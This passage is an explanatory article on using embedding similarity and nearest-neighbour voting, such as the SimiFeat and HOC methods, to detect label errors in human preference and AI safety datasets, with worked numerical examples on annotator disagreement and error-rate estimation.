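# Using embedding geometry to find label errors in human preference and safety datasets

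## Preference labels, safety labels and what counts as a mistake

Embedding-based methods for detecting label errors compare each label in a dataset with the labels of similar items. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. An algorithm then flags labels that disagree with those of nearby texts. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the datasets from which AI systems learn what people like and what they consider harmful. These labels record human judgments, so a flagged label may be a mistake or may reflect a view that few other people hold.

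### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator (a person who assigns labels) chose. In one pair from a widely used collection released by Anthropic, a user who has been asking an assistant for date ideas says board games are a great idea and asks whether it would recommend "any others". One response claims expertise in board games and offers to design a custom game for the couple. The other suggests dancing, a visit to the beach, a long hike or a cooking session. The annotator chose the board-game response. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, class this choice as a human mistake because the chosen response recommends nothing. Human mistakes are one of six sources of unreliability they found in the collection.

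*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered the pairs. Crowdworkers, people hired through online marketplaces, chatted with a language model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so in that half of the data the reply to encourage is the one the worker did not pick. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight in training, regardless of strength.

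The pairs serve to train a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust a chatbot so that its responses score highly. No annotator ever writes down a score, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward model $r$, it reads

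$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the two scores are equal, the gap $\Delta$ is 0 and the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

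Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Suppose the model already scores the better response 2 points higher. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.13, and the size of its slope, which determines how strongly the pair changes the scores, is 0.12. If the label is reversed, the loss is 2.13 and the slope 0.88, so the pair changes the scores about seven times as strongly. A correct label has the same effect when the model has the order wrong by the same margin, which is how the model learns from its mistakes. A large loss is therefore a reason to check a pair, but it does not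 prove that the label is wrong.

### Safety labels

A safety label usually applies to a single text or conversation. DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations from Google Research and two British universities, includes some very mild examples. *SimBench* (2025) reprints one in which a chatbot asks whether the user is going to be okay, hears that the user is fine, and says it is glad. The user answers "Yes", and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters decide whether that last reply is unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and false information, answering yes, no or unsure.

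In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected about 70 such ratings for each of 990 conversations and about 120 for each of another 350. In the smaller set, each rater answered 16 detailed questions, and a "yes" to any of them made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". They report that most annotation tasks use three to five raters.

BeaverTails, a larger dataset from Peking University, is closer to what developers train on. Crowdworkers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and the pair counted as safe only if it was free of risk in all 14. Accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness but still be unsafe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the safe and unsafe labels to train a moderation model, which screens a chatbot's answers. They also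 had workers rank responses by harmlessness and used the rankings to train a "cost model", which scores harmfulness as a reward model scores helpfulness. A wrong safety label trains the moderation model to block a harmless answer or let a dangerous one through.

### Slips, disagreements and minority views

In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) call a label incorrect if one true label exists and the annotator gave another. Their example is a news dataset in which someone tagged the city of Durban as a person. Preference and harm labels can rarely be judged so clearly, and agreement between annotators is correspondingly low. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two responses was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. Bai and colleagues found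 about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where human annotators of preference pairs agreed nearly 80% of the time.

An agreement rate near 62% is not enough to determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose that for every pair of responses, three quarters of people sincerely prefer one and a quarter prefer the other. Two people drawn at random then agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, and nobody has made a mistake. If everyone instead prefers the same response but clicks the wrong button a quarter of the time, the agreement rate is still 62.5%, but a quarter of the labels are errors.

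Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke and gets one about a deaf man at a concert. Ten people label the reply. Eight call it harmless, and two, both of whom are deaf, call it harmful.

One of the two may have meant to click "harmless", or may have thought that the task was to mark every mention of disability. Either would be a *label error*, which is a label that the annotator would withdraw on reflection or that breaks the labelling instructions. The other may know the joke as a common school taunt and stand by the label on reflection. That is a *minority judgment*, a sincere label that most annotators of the same item would not give. If the eight also have a defensible reason, such as that the joke mocks the concert promoter, then the item shows *valid disagreement*, which means that annotators gave it different labels, each for a defensible reason. Valid disagreement does not require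 a minority, because it can also occur when an item splits five to five.

The majority can also be wrong. If the eight annotators missed a slur in the punchline and would change their labels on learning what it meant, then eight of the ten labels are errors. What counts as an error also depends heavily on the instructions. If they define harm as physical danger, both "harmful" labels violate them, even if the annotators were sincere. The other eight labels may be the ones that violate the instructions if raters were told to mark anything the targeted group could reasonably find demeaning. Where the instructions leave the meaning of "harmful" to the worker, as Anthropic's largely did, labels can hardly violate them, so whether a label is an error depends almost entirely on what the annotator would say on a second look.

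Although the joke is invented, a study of ratings of online humour found the same pattern. *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) reports that women took more offence than men at texts about LGBT people, and men took more offence than women at texts about religion. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a group that a statement targets are usually well placed to judge whether it harms them, and that a majority vote hides their opinion because they are a small part of the annotator pool. The paper also grants that only some dissenters are better informed than the majority.

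An annotator's background is weak evidence about whether an odd label is sincere or a mistake. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. These effects were systematic but small. Annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once the model allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

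A dataset with one label per item gives even less evidence of whether a label is a mistake. The first release of BeaverTails assigned each of its 30,207 items to a single crowdworker. If the item is the concert joke and the label is "harmful", the record is identical whether the worker misclicked, misread the instructions or meant it. More ratings show that people disagree, but not why. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters of their smaller set for signs of careless work, such as suspicious speed or the same answer for every conversation, and they still write that separating sincere belief from rater error needs more work. Expert labels don't settle the question either. A trust-and-safety specialist also labelled each of those conversations and differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases, nearly always because the specialist saw a danger that the crowd did not. Which label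 is wrong in those cases depends on whose standard the dataset is supposed to record.

The most direct way to test whether a label is a mistake is to ask the annotators who gave it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain their labels and, at least a month later, judge whether each explanation made sense. They count a label as an error only if everyone who gave it rejects their own earlier explanations. Nobody did this for the board-game pair. Other people judged its label a mistake when they read the pair years later, and the original annotator may have taken "any others" to mean other board games.

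Asking an annotator again has a limit too, because it assumes the annotator has a settled view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They argue that some recorded choices express no preference at all. Such labels differ from minority judgments, and they are unusual as errors because there is no correct label to replace them with.

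### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which a model computes from a text or image and which is meant to place similar items close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Two are enough to show the principle. Suppose a model gives three questions these vectors:

| | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | How do I pick a lock? | (4, 3) |
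| B | How can I open a lock without the key? | (3, 4) |
| C | How do I make lentil soup? | (−3, 4) |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A, B and C all have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for A and B, (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 for A and C, and (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28 for B and C.

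The *k* nearest neighbours (k-NN) of an item are the *k* items whose embeddings are closest to its own. With *k* = 1, A's nearest neighbour is B, and B's is A. Every item has a nearest neighbour, even when nothing in the dataset resembles it. For example, the soup question's nearest neighbour is also B, although their similarity is only 0.28.

Now suppose an annotator labels A "unsafe" and B "safe". The two questions are almost the same request, so the clash suggests that one label is wrong, although it takes more neighbours to suggest which. This inference assumes clusterability, meaning that an item and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. But small details can change how harmful a prompt is while barely changing its embedding. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PluriHarms prompts for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 and found seven. By their own reading, three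 pairs were equivalent in meaning, and in the other four, one prompt deserved a higher harm rating than its neighbour. Seven pairs at a fairly loose threshold prove little about embeddings in general, but they show how close neighbours can deserve different labels.

### Precision and recall

A method's precision is the share of the labels it flags that are errors, and its recall is the share of all errors that it flags. If a dataset of 1,000 labels contains 100 errors, and a method flags 80 labels, 60 of them errors, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Flagging labels at random would give a precision of about 10%, the error rate of the dataset. The same precision is therefore a better result on a dataset with few errors than on one with many, where random flagging might do as well.

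As Klie and colleagues point out, low precision wastes the time of the people who check the flagged labels, and low recall leaves errors in place. If nobody checks the flagged labels, every false alarm deletes or reverses a correct label. Recall is hard to measure outside an experiment because it requires the total number of errors. Klie and colleagues suggest that experts carefully relabel a sample and estimate the total from that. Many studies instead plant artificial errors and count how many the method recovers, but Klie and colleagues found that randomly planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones.

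Measuring precision only requires judging whether each flagged label is wrong, but the answer depends on who judges. Suppose 12 of the 20 false alarms in the example are minority judgments like the one about the concert joke. A judge who asks the original annotators will report a precision of 75%, while one who takes a fresh majority vote will probably count those 12 as errors too and report 90% for the same 80 flags.

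## Finding wrong labels by asking the neighbours: the SimiFeat method

Checking labels against those of similar items is much older than modern embeddings. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, studied a two-step rule for classifying new items. The first step, "editing", deletes every example whose label disagrees with its three nearest neighbours. The second gives each new item the label of the nearest remaining example. In many problems this rule came close to the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, even with few labelled examples.

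Editing only works if nearby items are alike in what the labels describe, and distances between raw pixels or word counts are a poor guide to that. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) therefore first train a neural network on the noisy data and measure distances in its logit layer, which holds the class scores before they are turned into probabilities. They then delete the items whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours (50 neighbours in small datasets, 500 in larger ones) and train a new network on the rest. When they planted random errors, this method usually matched or beat its rivals. It did worse on the larger image datasets when the errors were systematic, meaning that mislabelled items from a given class always received the same wrong label. Systematic errors are harder to detect this way because an item's neighbours can share its wrong label.

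Bahri and colleagues also proved a guarantee for two classes. Given enough data, and provided that label probabilities change smoothly from one item to the next, the neighbours agree with a label exactly when it is the most probable label for that item, except when the two labels are almost equally likely. The most probable label for a photograph of a cat or dog is nearly always the true one, but for a judgment of harm it is only the most common judgment. A method that met this guarantee exactly would therefore flag every minority judgment.

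SimiFeat still uses neighbours to find wrong labels, but it doesn't train a network on the noisy labels. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022) argue that a network trained on wrong labels can memorise them. If it memorises a cat image labelled "dog", its logit layer places the image among the dogs, where the neighbours' labels match the wrong one. SimiFeat therefore takes embeddings from a model that was not trained on the noisy labels, such as one trained on other data or on unlabelled images.

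### Clusterability and the vote

Zhu, Dong and Liu formalise the assumption that neighbours share a true label. A dataset satisfies $(k, \delta_k)$ label clusterability if an item and *all* of its $k$ nearest neighbours belong to the same true class with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. The violation rate $\delta_k$ rises with $k$ because each additional neighbour might belong to a different class. It also depends on the embeddings and on whether the items have definite classes at all. If people could reasonably disagree about an item's label, the item has no single true label for its neighbours to share, whichever embedding is used.

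The simpler version of SimiFeat takes a vote among an item's ten nearest neighbours. It calculates the proportion of neighbours with each label and flags the item if its own label is not the most common one. Suppose an annotator has labelled the question "How do I pick a lock?" as unsafe. If seven of its ten neighbours are labelled "safe" and three "unsafe", the proportions are 0.7 and 0.3, so SimiFeat flags the label. For images, it repeats this 21 times with randomly altered copies and keeps the flags that appear in more than half of the rounds.

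### The ranking and its threshold

A vote treats a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split alike, although the first could easily be an accident of which neighbours happened to have wrong labels. The second version of SimiFeat instead gives every item a score and flags the lowest-scoring items in each class. The score is the cosine similarity between the neighbours' label proportions $\hat{y}$ and a vector with a 1 for the item's own label $j$ and 0 elsewhere, which simplifies to

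$$\text{Score}(\hat{y}, j) = \frac{\hat{y}[j]}{\|\hat{y}\|}.$$

An example adapted from the paper shows why the score is not just $\hat{y}[j]$, the share of neighbours with the same label. Two images are labelled "cat". The first has 40% cats and 60% dogs among its neighbours, and the second has 34% cats, 33% dogs and 33% birds. By share alone, the second image is more suspicious, even though "cat" is the most common label around it. The cosine scores are 0.55 for the first and 0.59 for the second, so the first image, whose neighbours are mostly dogs, ranks as more suspicious.

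This refinement doesn't change the order of items when there are only two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The share of "unsafe" neighbours then determines the share of "safe" ones, so the cosine score ranks items the same way as the plain share. In this case, the ranking method differs from the vote only in its cutoff for flagging labels.

SimiFeat draws that line by estimating how many labels in each class are wrong. For this it needs the *noise transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that an item of one true class was given each possible label. Suppose a dataset contains 800 safe texts and 200 unsafe ones, and the annotators have this matrix:

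| True class | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 20% | 80% |

They label 200 texts "unsafe": 160 of the unsafe texts and, by mistake, 40 of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of correct labels in this group, writing $Y$ for the true class and $\tilde{Y}$ for the label:

$$P(Y=\text{unsafe} \mid \tilde{Y}=\text{unsafe}) = \frac{P(\tilde{Y}=\text{unsafe} \mid Y=\text{unsafe})\,P(Y=\text{unsafe})}{P(\tilde{Y}=\text{unsafe})} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{0.20} = 0.80.$$

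SimiFeat therefore flags the lowest-scoring 20% of the "unsafe" labels, or 40 labels. Of the 800 "safe" labels, 95% are correct, so it flags the lowest-scoring 5%, another 40. If every wrong label scored lower than every correct one in its class, the 80 flagged labels would be exactly the 80 wrong ones.

### Estimating the error rate from agreement

We can't count the entries of the matrix directly because we don't know the true classes in a real dataset. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) showed how to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels alone. Their estimator is called HOC, for "high-order consensus", because it relies on how often neighbours' labels agree.

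The simplest case has two equally common classes, and annotators who give the wrong label with the same probability $e$ in both. Take an item and its nearest neighbour, and assume that they have the same true class and that annotators err on them independently. The two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Solving for $e$, and taking the solution below one half, gives

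$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If 82% of items have the same label as their nearest neighbour, then $\sqrt{2a-1} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, and the estimated error rate is 10%, without anyone having to check labels by hand.

Now suppose that the annotators still err 10% of the time, but the embeddings are worse, and 20% of nearest neighbours belong to the other true class. Two items of different classes get the same label only if exactly one of the labels is wrong, which has probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Overall agreement falls to

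$$0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.692.$$

The formula then gives an estimated error rate of 19%, almost double the previous estimate, although the annotators have made no additional mistakes. In a dataset of 1,000 labels, SimiFeat's ranking would flag about 190 labels when only 100 are wrong, so its precision could not exceed 53% even if it ranked every error at the top.

More generally, if a share $q$ of neighbours belongs to the other class, the estimate $\hat{e}$ satisfies $1-2\hat{e} = \sqrt{1-2q}\,(1-2e)$. The effect is largest, relative to the truth, when the labels are good:

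| Neighbours from the other class | Estimate if no labels are wrong | Estimate if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 11.3% | 19.0% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 24.7% |

Zhu, Song and Liu discuss this problem in an appendix, where they expect the estimate to fall between the true error rate and the rate at which a *neighbour's* label differs from the item's true class. In the example, those rates are 10% and 26%, and the estimate is 19%. They consider the distortion tolerable if few neighbours come from another class.

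Sincere disagreement inflates the estimate in the same way. When people split three to one over a group of near-identical texts, the formula turns the resulting 62.5% agreement into an error rate of 25%. Shared mistakes lower the estimate. If all annotators misread the instructions identically for one topic, their labels on that topic agree perfectly, and the estimated error rate there is zero.

The general case has three unknowns: the error rate in each class and the share of items that belong to the first class. Pairs of labels supply only two independent facts, namely how common each label is and how often neighbours agree. Two very different datasets can therefore look identical:

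| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that are truly safe | 50% | 80% |
| Safe texts labelled "unsafe" | 0% | 15% |
| Unsafe texts labelled "safe" | 40% | 10% |
| Labels that are "safe" | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs of neighbours both labelled "safe" | 58% | 58% |
| Triples of neighbours all labelled "safe" | 53.2% | 49.2% |

In dataset A, annotators miss two fifths of the unsafe texts. In dataset B, they miss a tenth, and most of their mistakes are safe texts labelled unsafe. Only the triples distinguish the two datasets. *InstanT* reproduces Liu and colleagues' general proof that three noisy labels per item are enough to determine the matrix, but two are not.

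The proof, in an appendix to *InstanT* (2023), relies on a theorem by Kruskal about when several noisy measurements of one hidden quantity are enough to recover it.

HOC forms a triple from the labels of each item and its two nearest neighbours. It counts how often each combination of three labels occurs, then searches for the matrix and class proportions that best reproduce those frequencies. Zhu, Song and Liu prove that only the true matrix fits perfectly when the two neighbours share the item's true class, annotators err independently, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one, and the matrix is invertible. The last condition rules out labels so noisy that they no longer distinguish the classes.

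The condition on neighbours was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. With embeddings from a network trained on correct labels, both neighbours shared the item's class more than 99% of the time. With a network trained on data in which 40% of labels were wrong, the figure fell to about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100.

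### How many neighbours to ask

A larger $k$ averages out more of the neighbours' wrong labels, but it also reaches further from the item, where more neighbours belong to other classes. Zhu, Dong and Liu combine the two effects in a lower bound for the case of two classes. The item's own label counts as one of the votes, so there are $k+1$ labels. If each is wrong with probability at most $e$, then

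$$P(\text{vote is correct}) \ge (1-\delta_k) \sum_{l=0}^{k'} \binom{k+1}{l} e^l (1-e)^{k+1-l}, \qquad k' = \left\lceil \tfrac{k+1}{2} \right\rceil - 1.$$

The first factor is the probability that all the neighbours share the item's true class. The second factor, the sum, is the probability that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. As $k$ grows, the first factor shrinks and the second tends to grow.

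With a 40% error rate, the second factor is 54% for five neighbours and 83% for twenty, a 1.52-fold increase. If five neighbours violate clusterability 20% of the time, using twenty raises the bound only if twenty violate it less than 47% of the time. With a 10% error rate, the second factor is already 98% for five neighbours, so twenty must violate clusterability less than about 21% of the time to raise the bound. Large neighbourhoods are therefore mainly useful when a large share of the labels is wrong. For most of the image embeddings that Zhu, Dong and Liu examined, the bound first rose with $k$ and then fell. They chose ten neighbours for all their CIFAR experiments.

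### Results on photographs

Zhu, Dong and Liu tested SimiFeat on human mistakes, using labels that crowdworkers had given to the CIFAR photographs. Judged by the datasets' original labels, about 16% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. They compared SimiFeat with methods including confident learning, which checks each label against the probabilities that a trained classifier predicts, and TracIn, which looks for items with an unusually strong influence on the model's predictions for those same items.

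In the first comparison, SimiFeat used embeddings from a network trained on the same photographs without labels, while the other methods trained networks on the noisy labels. In the second, every method started from the same embeddings, computed by CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The last row of the table shows the score for flagging every label in the dataset.

| F1 score (%) | CIFAR-10, separate features | CIFAR-10, CLIP features | CIFAR-100, separate features | CIFAR-100, CLIP features |
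|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat, ranking | 83.3 | 87.5 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| SimiFeat, vote | 82.3 | 87.4 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| Deep k-NN | 56.2 | 83.0 | 57.4 | 72.3 |
| Confident learning | 55.9 | 69.8 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| TracIn | 55.0 | 81.9 | 61.8 | 79.3 |
| Flagging everything | 28 | 28 | 57 | 57 |

In the first comparison, SimiFeat scored 83.3 on CIFAR-10 and confident learning scored 55.9, but much of SimiFeat's lead came from the embeddings. When deep k-NN also used CLIP, it trailed SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 by less than 5 points instead of 27, and TracIn matched SimiFeat on CIFAR-100. Confident learning stayed well behind. The CIFAR-100 scores are also less impressive than they look, because 40% of the labels are wrong and flagging every label would score 57.

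SimiFeat did not need strict clusterability to work well. With CLIP embeddings, only about 20% of CIFAR-100 items shared a true class with all their neighbours, yet SimiFeat reached an F1 of 79. The condition is hard to meet because a single neighbour from another class violates it. If each of ten neighbours independently has an 85% chance of sharing the item's class, all ten do so only $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, of the time. But on average 8.5 of the ten share it, which is enough for a vote to work. Even with two classes and 10% of labels wrong, at least six of the ten neighbours would have the item's correct label about 95% of the time. With a hundred classes the margin is wider, because neighbours from other classes and wrong labels can be scattered over many classes, so the correct label can win with well under half the votes.

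Real neighbours are not independent in this way. An item near the boundary between two classes may have mostly stray neighbours, while one in the middle of a class has none, so the vote's errors are concentrated on borderline items. Better embeddings also continued to help. On CIFAR-10, embeddings with a strict clusterability of 64% gave an F1 of 87, while embeddings from a network trained on the correct labels had a clusterability of 99% and gave an F1 of 98. Such a network isn't available to someone who needs to clean a dataset, but the result shows that the embeddings were the main limit on SimiFeat in these tests.

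Zhu, Dong and Liu also tried the method on Clothing1M, a set of a million product photographs. Its labels had not been fully verified, so they could not compute an F1 score. Instead, they deleted the flagged images and trained a classifier on the rest. With CLIP embeddings, SimiFeat discarded 30% of the images, and the classifier's best accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.5%. With embeddings from a model trained on general photographs, the best accuracy was 72.4%, or 73.6% after brief further training of that model on the clothing data. Deleting the flagged images therefore helped on balance, though many of their labels may have been correct.

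### Comparing items with clusters or a reference set

Another approach is to compare an item with a whole class instead of its immediate neighbours, for example with the average embedding of all "unsafe" texts. This works best if each class forms a single cluster. Neighbour methods do not require that. Zhu, Song and Liu point out that two clusters of the same class can lie far apart. For example, texts about picking locks and texts about self-harm may both be unsafe but have little else in common, so their average may resemble neither.

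Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, take a position between the two. They mislabelled 10% of a set of film reviews, trained the language model BERT on the set, and found that the mislabelled reviews were often still more similar to reviews of their true class than to the others. Their algorithm uses each item's nearest neighbours rather than averaging over whole classes. It finds the $k$ most similar items in a separate reference set of 1,000 and scores the item by the share of them that has its label. It can then delete the lowest-scoring items, or give them the most common label among their reference neighbours if more than 80% of those neighbours have it.

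The reference set came from data in which the experimenters had planted no errors, so wrong labels could not outnumber correct ones among the neighbours, as they can in SimiFeat. However, this approach requires 1,000 trustworthy labels. On a dataset of web search snippets in eight topics, $k$ had little effect on accuracy up to 20, but accuracy declined at higher values. On the film reviews, which are either positive or negative, accuracy rose with $k$ and then levelled off.

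Detection was better on the snippets than on the reviews. With 10% random errors, accuracy was 89% on the snippets and 73% on the reviews. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. By their approximate analysis of a trained network, items of the same class are about $N-1$ times as similar as items of different classes, where $N$ is the number of classes. The ratio is 7 for the snippets and 1 for the reviews, which would make the review classes impossible to tell apart. The real reviews were clearly easier to separate than that, and two datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for the formula. But if the pattern is real, errors would be harder to detect in safety labels, which often have just two values.

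The source of the embeddings mattered more. When Dang and colleagues replaced the trained BERT with Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model that they had not trained for either task, accuracy fell from 89% to 62% on the snippets and from 73% to 30% on the reviews. A general-purpose embedding may place two reviews of the same film close together even if one praises it and the other pans it. Avoiding training kept SimiFeat from memorising label errors on photographs, but it could make the method less accurate on text.

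Deleting suspicious items worked better than relabelling them in some experiments and worse in others. When Dang and colleagues planted errors in dense groups of similar snippets, the accuracy of a model trained on the data rose from 79.4% to 81.5% after deletion and to 83.4% after relabelling. When they planted errors the same way in the film reviews, deletion raised accuracy from 86.0% to 87.8%, but relabelling lowered it to 84.7%. All the errors in these experiments were artificial, including a systematic kind meant to imitate human disagreement.

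### Datasets with few errors

Most tests of SimiFeat used data in which at least a sixth of the labels were wrong. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) tried the ranking version on cleaner data in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*. They first repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with planted error rates between 1% and 40%. At 30% systematic errors, F1 was 0.81, close to the original 0.84. As expected from the arithmetic of stray neighbours, F1 was poor at low error rates with all five embedding models they tried, because HOC overestimated the number of errors and SimiFeat flagged many correct labels.

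Sieberichs and colleagues then turned to object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object in a photograph and name what is inside. They cut out every box and treated it as a separate image. Their first dataset was a version of VOC2012, a collection of everyday scenes, in which others had already corrected the known mistakes. SimiFeat flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 of its 43,294 boxes, or 4% to 11%, depending on the embedding model. They inspected every flagged box and found 63 genuine errors across all five models. Even with the most selective model, only about 2% of the flagged boxes were genuine errors. Most of its false alarms were objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, and so looked unlike others of their kind.

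Planting errors in this dataset exposed a second weakness. Random errors were easy to find, and F1 reached about 0.95 when 40% of labels were wrong. When Sieberichs and colleagues changed labels to the next class on a fixed list, F1 fell once the error rate passed 10% and settled near 0.6. People make up almost half of the objects in VOC2012, and the next class on the list is "potted plant", which is rare, so even a modest error rate among people produced more false "potted plant" labels than there were real potted plants. HOC estimated similar error rates for both classes and flagged far too many correct "person" labels. A safety dataset can have the same imbalance. If 950 of 1,000 texts are safe, and annotators wrongly mark a tenth of those as unsafe, the 95 false "unsafe" labels outnumber the 50 texts that really are unsafe.

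The final test used KITTI, a set of street scenes with 51,853 boxes and an unknown number of natural errors. A version of CLIP, the best single model for finding wrong class names, flagged 4,272 boxes. The researchers judged that 938 of these had an error of some kind, a precision of 22%, and that 655 had the wrong class name. All five models together found 1,195 wrong class names, so each model missed many that others caught. The method is still fast enough to help choose which labels people should check, since processing all of VOC2012 took between 5 and 16 minutes. Deleting the flagged boxes without checking them would have discarded several correct annotations for every faulty one.

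About nine in ten of the wrong class names in KITTI came from one category, "Don't Care", which marks regions with unlabelled or ambiguous objects. Many of these regions contained something the researchers could recognise, such as a distant car, whose embedding lay among those of labelled cars. "Don't Care" is a label error in these cases if the instructions required annotators to name every vehicle they could identify, but not if annotators were free to skip vehicles too small or unclear to matter.

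## Do nearby texts share a label? Tests on text classification

SimiFeat worked well on photographs partly because the label names the object in the picture, and pictures of the same kind of object tend to look alike. A safety label instead records whether a text is unsafe, which can differ between similar texts. A text that explains how to pick a lock and one that declines to do so have the same subject and much of the same wording, but only the first is likely to be unsafe.

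### How topic can dominate distance

Datasets such as BeaverTails label a question together with its answer. Suppose two chatbots answer the same question about picking a neighbour's lock, and one gives instructions while the other refuses. Both items contain that question, and both answers probably mention the lock and the neighbour, so an embedding that mainly reflects subject matter will place them close together.

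Three made-up embeddings illustrate the consequence. In each one, the first number measures how much the text is about locks, the second measures how much it is about poisons, and the third is 1 if the answer gives instructions and −1 if it refuses.

| Item | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Locks, refusal | (3, 0, −1) |
| Locks, instructions | (3, 0, 1) |
| Poisons, refusal | (0, 3, −1) |

Each vector has length √10. The cosine similarity between the two lock items is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and between the two refusals it is 1/10 = 0.1, so the lock refusal's nearest neighbour has the opposite label. If topic has strength $t$ and stance has strength $s$, the two similarities are $(t^2-s^2)/(t^2+s^2)$ and $s^2/(t^2+s^2)$. The first is larger when $t^2 > 2s^2$, so the item with the opposite label is closer once topic is more than about 1.4 times as strong as stance.

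A vote among the ten nearest texts can still work if the dataset covers the topic well, so correct labels on rare topics are most at risk of being flagged. Other refusals about locks would be closer to a lock refusal than lock instructions are, and thirty of them would fill all ten places in the vote. If there are only three, lock instructions could take the other seven places, and the vote would flag a correct label by 7 to 3.

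The problem seems to persist in recent models, judging by the PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined and the poor results that Dang and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B.

### Noise estimates on text and tables

*Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) tested how well methods developed on images estimate the noise transition matrix for other data. For two classes, its measure of error is the gap between the estimated and true mislabeling rates, averaged over the classes. If annotators mislabel 30% of each class and a method estimates 40%, the error is 0.1. Assuming every label is a coin flip (a 50% rate) would give an error of 0.2.

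They planted errors in about 30% of the labels in several text and tabular datasets, then ran HOC and two methods that train a classifier. The estimates were off by 0.05 or more in 83% of the tests and by 0.1 or more in 57%. The same methods had been off by about 0.05 on CIFAR-10. An error of 0.1 is also worse with two classes than with ten, because it is half the error of a coin flip.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to parts of the embedding that have little to do with the label, such as traces of common words like "the" and "is". Ordinary cosine similarity gives these parts the same weight as the rest. Their remedy gives each part $i$ a weight $w_i$:

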